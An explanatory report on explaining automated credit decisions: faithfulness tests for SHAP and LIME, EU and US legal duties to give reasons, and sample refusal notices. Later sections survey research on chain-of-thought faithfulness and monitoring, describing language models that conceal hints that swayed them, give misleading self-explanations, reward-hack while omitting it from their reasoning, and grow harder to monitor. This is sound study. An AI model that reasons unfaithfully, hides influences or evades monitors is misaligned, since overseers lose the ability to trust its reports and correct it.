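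*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on defendants and tested combinations of LIME and SHAP, some of which detected the hidden bias substantially better than either method alone. This makes cheating harder, but a developer who knows which combination an auditor uses may be able to adapt.

### Testing faithfulness

Most unfaithful explanations are probably honest mistakes, and recent tests give some idea of how common these are. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) created data from known rules with 20 factors, of which only five or six mattered. Katakam then trained a neural network on the data and tested how well five explanation methods identified the factors that mattered in each case. Katakam works at the credit company Credit Karma and proposed one of the five methods, so the results for SHAP and LIME are most useful here.

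| Rule behind the data | SHAP: relevant factors found | LIME: relevant factors found | SHAP: weight on irrelevant factors | LIME: weight on irrelevant factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 80% | 92% | 16% | 17% |
| Curved relationships | 52% | 42% | 41% | 62% |
| Interacting factors | 48% | 37% | 50% | 63% |

Both methods did well on weighted sums, the rules a lender least needs them to explain. On the harder rules, they missed about half of the relevant factors or more, and LIME gave most of its weight to factors with no influence on the true answer. Guessing would find 25 to 30 per cent of the relevant factors.

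These figures may understate how faithful the explanations were to the network, because they compare each explanation with the rule that generated the data rather than with what the network learned. The network matched the label of every training example, including labels with random errors, so it had probably picked up some irrelevant factors. An explanation that named those factors would have been faithful to the network. Katakam reduces this problem by leaving out cases that the network got wrong, but doesn't remove it.

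*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) instead checks explanations against the models, using many models of similar accuracy. On Californian house prices, SHAP and LIME each failed its faithfulness test 6 per cent of the time. On wine quality, which was predicted from 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP failed 26 per cent of the time and LIME 20 per cent. Credit records also contain many correlated factors, such as income, debt and card balances, so the wine result may be the better guide for a lender.

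Tests of an explanation's faithfulness can also conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In the loan example, two of these tests disagree if the explanation for the refusal is "one missed payment". One test replaces the named factor with its average value to see whether the result changes. The score rises to 380 and the lender approves, so the explanation passes. Another test keeps the named factor and sets the rest to average. The score is then 370 and the lender also approves, so the explanation fails because a missed payment wasn't enough to cause the refusal by itself.

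Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone who chooses a test must justify it by the explanation's claim and purpose. An applicant mostly wants to know what kept them from getting the loan, so removing the factor is the more relevant test. It is also easy to run. Before sending a letter, the lender can change each named factor in the record, run the model again and check whether the score changes as described. Counterfactuals are easier to check because a single run shows whether a suggested change leads to approval, even if nobody can interpret the model, although it can't show that the lender chose the most useful change.

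### The legal right to reasons in the European Union

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

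The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used and how. Sending a complex formula or describing every step isn't enough, because most people could not follow either. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse a company from this duty. The Court added that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but the Court left that question to the Austrian court that had referred the case.

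The words "actually applied" make the faithfulness of an explanation a legal matter. If a lender sends a list of factors from LIME but its network relied on something else, the lender has arguably not explained the principles it applied. The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the result it gave the customer and the one that led to the refusal.

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to give further details, claiming they were trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because the law generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret. A lender can therefore still keep its formula from applicants in some cases, but it can't decide alone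 whether secrecy is justified. The ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025).

This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In the invented case, the lender might argue that the right doesn't apply because a loan officer upheld the refusal, but that argument is weak if officers almost never depart from the score. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision when another company relies heavily on it.

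Article 86 of the AI Act helps close this gap because it also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring. It applies where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, but only if other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

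As of December 2026, it is unclear whether people can use Article 86 of the AI Act yet. Most of the Act began to apply in August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the duties for high-risk systems that the EU postponed to December 2027. But the EU did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and Article 86 depends on them. A lender can argue that nobody can use Article 86 until those rules apply, so an applicant refused in 2026 is safer relying on the GDPR.

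### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have an older, narrower duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, an applicant refused credit is entitled to the specific, principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards. According to the official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "debt ratio" might be an acceptable reason in America and too brief in Europe.

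The commentary allows more than one way of picking the reasons. The lender may compare the applicant with everyone who applied, or with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. In the loan example, income would be the second reason if the applicant were compared with everyone who applied, but it would not be a reason under the other comparison. Two lenders using the same formula could therefore lawfully give different reasons for refusing the same person.

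The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, had published circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex algorithms. It withdrew them in 2025, according to Shanklin and colleagues. The regulation still applies, so a lender that uses a neural network must still give specific and accurate reasons, but it has less official guidance on how to do so.

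### A notice for the refused applicant

The lender could write one notice that meets the European requirements and contains the reasons that American law demands:

> We have refused your loan application of 2 March. A computer program estimated the risk that you would fall three months behind within two years, using only your income, your missed payments and your debts as a share of your income. It gave your application a score of 340, and we approve applications that score 360 or more. Because you scored between 330 and 359, a loan officer, [name], also read your application and could have approved it. The officer upheld the refusal on 10 March because your documents showed no savings or other income that would offset the risk. There are three main reasons for your score. The most important is a missed payment on a phone bill last August, which [credit bureau] reported and matched to you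 by name and date of birth. The second is your income, which is €40,000 according to your payslips, compared with an average of €45,000 among our applicants. The third is your debts, which are €14,000 according to [credit bureau], or 35 per cent of your income, compared with an average of 30 per cent. If the missed payment is not yours, you can tell us. Without it, you would have scored 390 and we would have approved the loan. If it is yours, you would have reached 360 with debts of €10,000, or with an income of about €43,600 and the same debts. These figures apply to our current scoring rules, which may change. You can write to [contact] to ask a second officer to reconsider, send us comments or documents, or request a copy of the data we used. You can also complain to [data protection authority].

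The notice uses the Shapley values to order the reasons but leaves out the values, because few people would understand a loss of 40 points compared with somebody who has missed a fifth of a payment. It gives the score the applicant would have had without the missed payment, which the applicant can use at once. It also names the comparison group, so that the applicant can see what "main reasons" means.

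The officer's reason has its own paragraph because the score alone doesn't explain the refusal. The officer could have approved the loan, so a notice that listed only the three factors would misdescribe the decision. The reason must also come from the officer's record. If the record shows only that the officer clicked "uphold", the lender can't truthfully state the officer's reason.

A notice sent in the United States would also need standard items such as the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender and a statement that the law forbids discrimination in lending. Because the decision is partly based on a credit bureau's file, the lender would also have to explain how to get a free copy of that file and dispute it.

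If the lender used a neural network, it could keep the same layout but would have to test each statement. It would run the network on the record without the missed payment, with €10,000 of debt, and with the higher income, and print only the results it obtained. The order of the reasons would be less certain. If two attribution methods, applied with the same comparison group, put different factors first, the lender should find out why before it sends the letter. If it can't, it doesn't know its principal reason for refusing the loan, and it should ask a person to decide the application again for reasons they can state.

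## Showing how a language model reached its answer

The notice told the applicant that the officer refused the application because the documents showed no savings or other income. Suppose the officer had asked the lender's language model whether the applicant's letter contained anything to offset a score of 340, instead of reading the letter, and the model had answered no. The lender could then explain the refusal truthfully only if it could explain the model's answer. Attribution methods such as SHAP can rank the words of a letter, but they disagree with one another even more on text than on tables.

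A reader could mistake any of these for the model's reasoning:

- Internal computation: the model converts the letter into numbers, passes them through many layers of sums, and ends with a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. This computation produced the answer, but nobody can read billions of multiplications.
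- Written reasoning: this is the text that the model writes before its answer, also known as its chain of thought. It might read, "The contract ends in June. The letter mentions no savings." The model processes this text again for each new token, so the text can affect the answer.
- An explanation on request: this is what the model writes if the officer asks "Why?" afterwards. The answer already exists by then, so the explanation can't have helped to produce it.

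Even researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as a record of its computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved written reasoning. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument would fail if the text did not reflect what the model had computed. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

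### Planting a hint

The most common test of written reasoning checks whether it mentions a factor known to have changed the answer. Researchers ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, and keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The disclosure rate is the share of those cases where the reasoning mentions the hint.

The lender could run this test on its own model. Suppose it takes 1,000 letters that the model judged favourably and adds a colleague's note, "Looks like a refusal to me", to each file. The model then judges 120 of them unfavourably, and its written reasoning mentions the note in 48 of those cases. The disclosure rate is 48 / 120, or 40 per cent. Because the model's output is partly random, the lender should also rerun the letters without the note. If the model judges 20 of them unfavourably anyway, the note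 accounts for about 100 of the 120 changes, and the rate is closer to 48 per cent.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023, which Barez and colleagues describe. They arranged the example multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their written reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong option and no mention of the pattern.

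Those models wrote out their steps only when prompted. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of these using six types of hint, one of which placed the answer in a tag that looked like data about the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that the unfaithful texts in this study were longer than the faithful ones. Detail is therefore no evidence that an account is complete. Young also notes that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more often but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

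Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. When the hint was a person suggesting the answer, models disclosed it 53.9 per cent of the time, one of the two lowest rates for any type of hint. This is a concern for the lender because a colleague's note is this type of hint.

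These rates depend heavily on the test's details. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, not 39. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave the same model 445 logic puzzles, and that it mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. The rates also depend on scoring. Under the rules in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), a model that picks an option because it "seems to be the expected answer" has acknowledged the hint, though a stricter marker could disagree. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A lender therefore can't copy a rate from a published test into its own documentation, and has to test the model with hints that its own files are likely to contain.

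Some researchers object that the test is too harsh, because a text can leave out a hint and still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) samples many answers to each question and measures how often at least one mentions the hint. When the hint was a claim that a professor had suggested the answer, at least one of 16 answers from gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, mentioned it close to 90 per cent of the time, while two other models stayed below 50 per cent. The paper takes this as a sign that much apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness.

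The 90 per cent is less reassuring than it looks. If every sample has the same chance p of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

1 − (1 − p)^16

This reaches 90 per cent when p is only about 13 per cent. The refused applicant gets only one answer, not 16. If that answer omits the note that changed the decision, it is of no use for contesting the refusal, whether it is called incomplete or unfaithful. But the objection does show that leaving out one factor doesn't make the rest of the explanation false.

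Developers can train models to mention hints more often. *CRoS* (2026) describes one such method and gives examples in which the trained model mentions a hint that a comparison model uses without mentioning it. In each of these examples, both models still switch from a correct answer to the wrong one suggested by the hint. The training makes the model disclose the hint more often but doesn't remove the hint's influence, so the lender would still have to keep colleagues' notes out of the file.

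### Cutting and altering the text

A hint test shows whether the text leaves something out. It doesn't show whether the answer depends on what the text does contain. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by interfering with the written reasoning of a model with 175 billion parameters. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions, collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, and then:

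- cut the text off after each sentence and made the model answer at once
- inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there
- replaced the whole text with rows of dots
- had another model reword the text.

Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short at different points and checked whether its answer changed. If the answer stays the same however early they cut, the model had probably reached it before writing the reasoning. They plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the reasoning it received, and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means that cutting never changed the answer.

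| Questions | Area for cutting | Area for added mistakes | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% and 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% and 43% |
| MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% and 71% |
| ARC Easy (primary school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% and 96% |

The reasoning changed the final answer on more than 60 per cent of the algebra problems, but on less than 10 per cent of the questions in the three easiest sets. On primary school science, it had almost no effect on the answer. How much the model depends on its reasoning has little to do with whether the reasoning helps, since on the logic questions the model depended on it but gained only one percentage point in accuracy.

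The dots didn't raise accuracy, so the model was not just using the extra computation that a longer text allows. Rewording barely lowered accuracy, which suggests that the model had not hidden information in its choice of words. Both results may be out of date. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which suitably trained models used filler tokens to solve problems they had previously failed.

Lanham and colleagues had no independent record of the model's actual reasoning to compare with their results. Cutting a line from the model's text can leave the answer unchanged even if the model would have used that line. For example, a model that has memorised √144 = 12 will give 12 with or without the line "12 × 12 = 144". An edit may also change the answer only because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write.

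A careful reader can catch some unfaithful text without any of these tests. Barez and colleagues describe a kind of case in which a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 in its written reasoning, then uses the correct value of 13 when it adds up the sides, without mentioning the error. The correct value must have come from somewhere other than the written steps.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match each test to the failure it detects. Hint tests detect reasoning that the model constructs to fit an answer it already has. Cutting or altering the reasoning detects text that the answer doesn't depend on, and rewording it detects hidden codes. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish the results of all these tests for each major model, before and after the later stages of training. Their audit, which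 runs to mid-October 2026, found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did so. OpenAI and Anthropic published some faithfulness results, but they used different methods, so a buyer can't compare the results.

### When a model has to write things down

The algebra results suggest a reason to trust written reasoning more on hard problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several rival companies and independent institutes, traces this reason to the structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, say 100. A result that emerges at layer 90 can go back through layer 10 only if the model writes it as a token and takes that token in again at the first layer. A long enough chain of steps must therefore pass through the text,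 much as a person needs paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to write out its reasoning from its propensity to do so even when it doesn't need to. The propensity is useful, but a change in training could remove it. The need is more reliable, although it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. A model could also in principle use words with meanings that people can't decode, but in practice models learn from human writing and mostly use words as people do.

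Written reasoning can be valuable for monitoring even when it isn't a complete explanation, because a monitor, usually another model, needs only one revealing sentence. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have often written sentences such as "Let's hack". Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a system's behavior, such as whether it will cheat on a task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability* found leading models generally but not perfectly monitorable, and usually more so when they reasoned for longer.

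A current model can easily check a one-page letter for savings, so it doesn't need to write out its steps. If the lender instead asked it to work out an average income from 24 irregular payslips, it would probably have to write out more of the calculation, and an officer could check the sums. Even then, the text might not reveal why the model ignored one of the payslips. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about process, such as which steps a model took, from questions about influence, meaning why it gave a certain answer. A refused applicant who suspects that a foreign name counted against them is asking about influence, which the officer can't determine by checking the sums.

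### Newer models need the text less

The argument from necessity weakens as models do more work per token. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model performs without written reasoning, and controllability, which is how well it can shape its written reasoning when told to, for example by leaving out a topic.

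Performance without written reasoning improved as perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training, and a model that typically gives the right next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Lowering perplexity is a main aim of building a better model, so the loss of monitorability comes partly from ordinary progress. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. Some architectural changes also improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

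The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, likewise reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Davies and Bearman cite similar admissions from developers. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra from earlier models, and Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained legible. Press reports attribute part of the change in Astra to a looped transformer, which can send its results through the same layers several times before it writes a token. That would reduce the need to write out reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues rely on. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

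Developers can also make models' written reasoning less informative by rewarding them in training for reasoning that looks good. Google measured this in a small experimental run, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The written reasoning omitted 11.2 per cent of the model's reward hacks (cases where it exploited a flaw in the scoring) at the start of the run and 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. A supplier that advertises tidy and polite written reasoning should therefore be able to tell the lender whether it trained the model to write that way.

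### Hidden and summarised reasoning

A deployer often can't see the written reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the access to reasoning that suppliers documented in May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the text itself. Anthropic's documentation listed full, summarised and omitted reasoning. The default varied by model, and Fable and Mythos omitted the reasoning by default. Google let users view the thinking process in its Agent Studio console.

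Suppliers have reasons to withhold a model's reasoning text: competitors can use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Korbak and colleagues add that if customers and journalists could read every line, a company would be under pressure to train the reasoning to look safe and avoid embarrassment, which might make the reasoning reveal less. They don't recommend for or against publication. Their argument is a reasonable one for withholding the text from the public, but not from an auditor.

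A summary of the written reasoning is a new text, usually written by a model. Suppose the reasoning contains 3,000 words on the applicant's contract, employer and savings, and one clause reading "the note suggests refusal, so I should look for support". A fair 100-word summary could easily leave out that clause, although it is the only one that would help the applicant. A summary also tends to lose false starts and doubts. A lender that has only the summary can't test the reasoning by cutting or altering it. If the summary doesn't mention the note, the lender can't tell whether the reasoning did.

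Research on final answers gives some idea of how much depends on which text people read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 models:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the written reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | about 32% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
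| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases. Young found a similar gap by searching for keywords, and suggests that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it. The hint may also be missing because the prompt asked for an answer, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't normally list what influenced it. Either way, a lender that stores only the answers discards most of the evidence.

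Suppliers can give selected outsiders access to the full text of a model's reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received raw reasoning from the companies that took part in its pilot risk assessment, and Davies and Bearman recommend similar access for governments and accredited researchers. A lender has less bargaining power than a government, but it can choose a supplier that returns the full text or run a model with downloadable parameters on its own computers. In either case, it can save the reasoning with the rest of the case record. If neither option is practical, the lender should tell the applicant that it holds only a summary of the reasoning.

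### Asking the model to explain itself

An officer who can't see the written reasoning may ask the model why it answered as it did. The reply will usually be fluent, but the model generates it from the text of the conversation, not from a log of its earlier computation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of such explanations varied greatly between models and tasks, and concluded that people can't generally trust them.

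*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give different explanations for the same input on different runs. If the officer asks five times and gets the contract as the reason three times and the employer twice, the lender has no obvious way to choose between the two explanations. Asking for an explanation along with the answer may not help, since the extra instruction can make the answer worse.

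These explanations still contain some information about how a model behaves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne and colleagues had other models predict what a model would do, with and without seeing that model's explanation of its behaviour. The explanations corrected between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent of the wrong predictions, depending on the model. Even the most helpful explanations left nearly two-thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected. The gains were similar when the predictors received written reasoning instead.

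A model's explanation of its own answer is a reasonable source of hypotheses to test. If the explanation is that a temporary contract counted against the applicant, the lender can change "temporary" to "permanent" in the letter, run both versions several times, and compare the answers. If the change makes no difference, the lender shouldn't repeat the explanation to the applicant.

### Tracing the computation

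Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to read the model's internal computation directly. A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a French word or a number near 60. They draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Its points are the input tokens, the active features and the output, and its arrows show how strongly each point raised or lowered the next. Because the graph comes from a simplified copy of the model, researchers check it by suppressing a feature in the original and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

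In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used several routes at once. One estimated the size of the result, using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Another worked out that the last digit was 5, since 6 + 9 = 15. Together these gave 95, the only number in the nineties that ends in 5. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was instead that it had added the digits column by column and carried the one.

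That is how schoolbooks explain addition, and the model learned to explain addition from human writing. It learned to add by a separate process, which left no description in words. A model can therefore give a correct answer and a valid method for reaching it while misdescribing the method it used. This hardly matters for a sum, because anyone can check that 95 is correct. A judgement about an applicant's prospects can't be checked that way, so a textbook account of prudent lending could hide almost any other basis for the decision.

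Barez and colleagues describe another case that is closer to the lender's problem. The prompt gave a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The written reasoning reached 4 in several steps. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to the hinted answer. A hint test could have shown that the hint affected the answer, but only the trace showed how the model had fitted the steps to the hint.

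But tracing often fails. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only part of the mechanism. Most of those prompts were short, far shorter than a loan file with a letter and several pages of written reasoning.

Work from 2026 has made tracing easier mainly by changing the model. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most of the connections are zero, and found compact circuits that were easier to identify. These sparse models perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size, and Barez and colleagues consider it impractical at present to make them large enough to match modern systems. For existing models, Barez and colleagues report that the most detailed tracing methods still scale poorly, while methods that need less computation give a coarse picture or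 show only which activity accompanies an output. Sparse transformers are a counterpart to the readable models Rudin recommends, but a lender cannot yet buy one. A lender also cannot trace a supplier's model without access to its parameters.

### What the lender can truthfully tell the applicant

The lender can confidently report the model's output and the results of its own tests, but it has to be more careful when explaining why the model produced that output.

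| Statement to the applicant | What the lender needs before making it |
|---|---|
| "A language model told the officer that your letter showed no savings or other income." | The saved answer |
| "Before answering, the model wrote that your contract ends in June." | The full written reasoning; if the lender has only a summary, it should call it one |
| "The model gave this answer because your contract ends in June." | Tests on this letter showing that the contract changes the answer, and even then "partly because" is safer |
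| "The model did not take your nationality into account." | More than any current method can provide; the lender can report how often changing the nationality changed the answer |

Copying the model's written reasoning into the notice may not satisfy the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because that text may leave out what decided the case. The lender could add a paragraph like this one instead, with invented results:

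> A language model processed your letter, and the loan officer relied on its answer that the letter showed no savings or other income. We can't see every step the model took to produce that answer. A colleague's note in your file suggested refusal, so we ran the model 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. It gave the same answer 97 times with the note and 96 times without, so we found no sign that the note affected the result. If your letter does mention savings or other income, you can tell us where, and an officer will read it.

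The last sentence may be the most useful, because the applicant can check the model's claim against the letter without knowing anything about language models. The lender can make this easier by having the model quote the passages relevant to its answer and printing them in the notice. A quotation doesn't prove that the model relied on that passage, but the applicant can see at once if the quotation is wrong or if the model missed the paragraph about a savings account.

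## Documenting the training data

The scorecard's 50-point deduction for a missed payment comes from the loans of earlier borrowers, so the applicant's record and letter can't show why it is 50. The lender's language model was trained to process letters using a far larger body of text, most of it written by people with no connection to the lender.

People ask about training data for different reasons. Rights holders, such as illustrators or newspapers, want to know whether a developer used their work. Auditors want to know whether the data suited the system's purpose. People affected by the system may ask whether the data covered people in their situation or included their own details.

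### From a sentence to the complete data

A developer can disclose very different amounts, and each level of detail answers different questions.

| Disclosure | Rights holder | Auditor | Affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category summary, such as "public web pages and licensed data" | Could my kind of work be in there? | Which kinds of data should I ask about? | Did the developer use customers' data at all? |
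| Datasheet | How did the developer collect works, and did it respect opt-outs? | Who is missing, and what did the developer remove? | Does the data cover people like me? |
| List of sources | Did the developer use my website, or an archive that holds my work? | Can I get the same sources and check them? | Did a service I use supply data? |
| Searchable index | Is this paragraph of mine in the data? | Does the data contain test questions or illegal material? | Does my name appear? |
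| The data themselves | How much of my work is there, and in which version? | Are the developer's counts right? | Little more than an index would show |

A more detailed level of disclosure doesn't always include everything in the less detailed ones. Someone with the lender's complete loan file could count the self-employed borrowers in it, but couldn't see which loans the lender had deleted beforehand, or why. A datasheet can record those deletions and the reasons for them.

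### A datasheet for the loan model

Gebru and colleagues proposed this format in 2018, in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a sheet of details with each component. The Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training Data Brief* lists the stages that a datasheet covers: motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. A short one for the invented scorecard could look like this:

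| Stage | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Motivation | To predict whether a borrower will fall three months behind within two years |
| Composition | 40,000 loans granted from 2019 to 2022, of which 2,800 (7 per cent) fell behind; 600 (1.5 per cent) went to self-employed borrowers, who make up 12 per cent of today's applicants |
| Collection | The lender's own files and credit bureau records; refused applicants do not appear, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid |
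| Processing | Removed 2,100 loans without a full year of payslips, 1,500 of them to self-employed borrowers |
| Uses | Personal loans; the lender has not tested accuracy for self-employed applicants |
| Distribution | Auditors may inspect the data at the lender's offices |
| Maintenance | The credit risk team reviews the data every January |

The composition entry shows the gap, and the processing entry explains about a third of it. Before the lender cleaned the file, self-employed borrowers had 2,100 of 42,100 loans, or 5 per cent. The payslip rule removed most of these loans, presumably because few self-employed people have payslips. The datasheet doesn't explain why the original share was only 5 per cent. Fewer self-employed people may have applied in those years, or the lender may have refused more of them.

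If these 600 self-employed borrowers fell behind at the average rate, only 42 of them did so. By the usual sampling formula, their true rate could easily lie between 5 and 9 per cent. With so few cases, salaried borrowers almost entirely determined the weight of 4 points per thousand euros of income. A steady salary and a fluctuating income of the same size may not predict repayment equally well.

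The datasheet gives an auditor a specific test to ask for and a self-employed applicant a good reason to ask for a human decision. It doesn't prove that the scorecard is unfair to self-employed people, because they might repay exactly as predicted.

The two main laws on publishing training data wouldn't require this datasheet, because they cover only generative and general-purpose AI. They do apply to whoever supplies the lender's language model. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, including credit-scoring systems, to describe where their data came from and how they selected and cleaned it, but that documentation is for authorities, and the requirement has been postponed to December 2027.

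### California's twelve topics

California passed its Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a summary of their training data on their websites before releasing a generative AI system to Californians. The requirement covers systems released since 2022. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) points out that the law also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. A lender that fine-tuned a chatbot on customers' letters and offered it to the public could therefore have to post its own summary.

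Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the twelve topics. Developers must disclose:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a range
- the types of data
- whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
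- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or processing, and its purpose
- when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which AI models generate.

The disclosure law has no penalties of its own. A legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. The disclosure law requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't define how much detail it must include. Much of the later dispute comes from that phrase.

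### The European template

The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists the fields that summary must contain. The template covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. It excludes documents that a model retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them. The duty applies to models placed on the market since 2 August 2025, while developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

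Developers give the size of their data in one of three broad bands for each medium. They must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data they used for that medium. A developer that used public text datasets totalling 10 trillion tokens, for example, must name any dataset larger than 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 pirated books with 130,000 tokens each has only 26 billion tokens, so the developer could describe it in general terms without naming it.

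In the template, developers list the top 10 per cent of the domains they crawled themselves, ranked by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large newspaper's site would probably be on such a list, but an illustrator's small portfolio site would not. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer requests about domains that are not listed.

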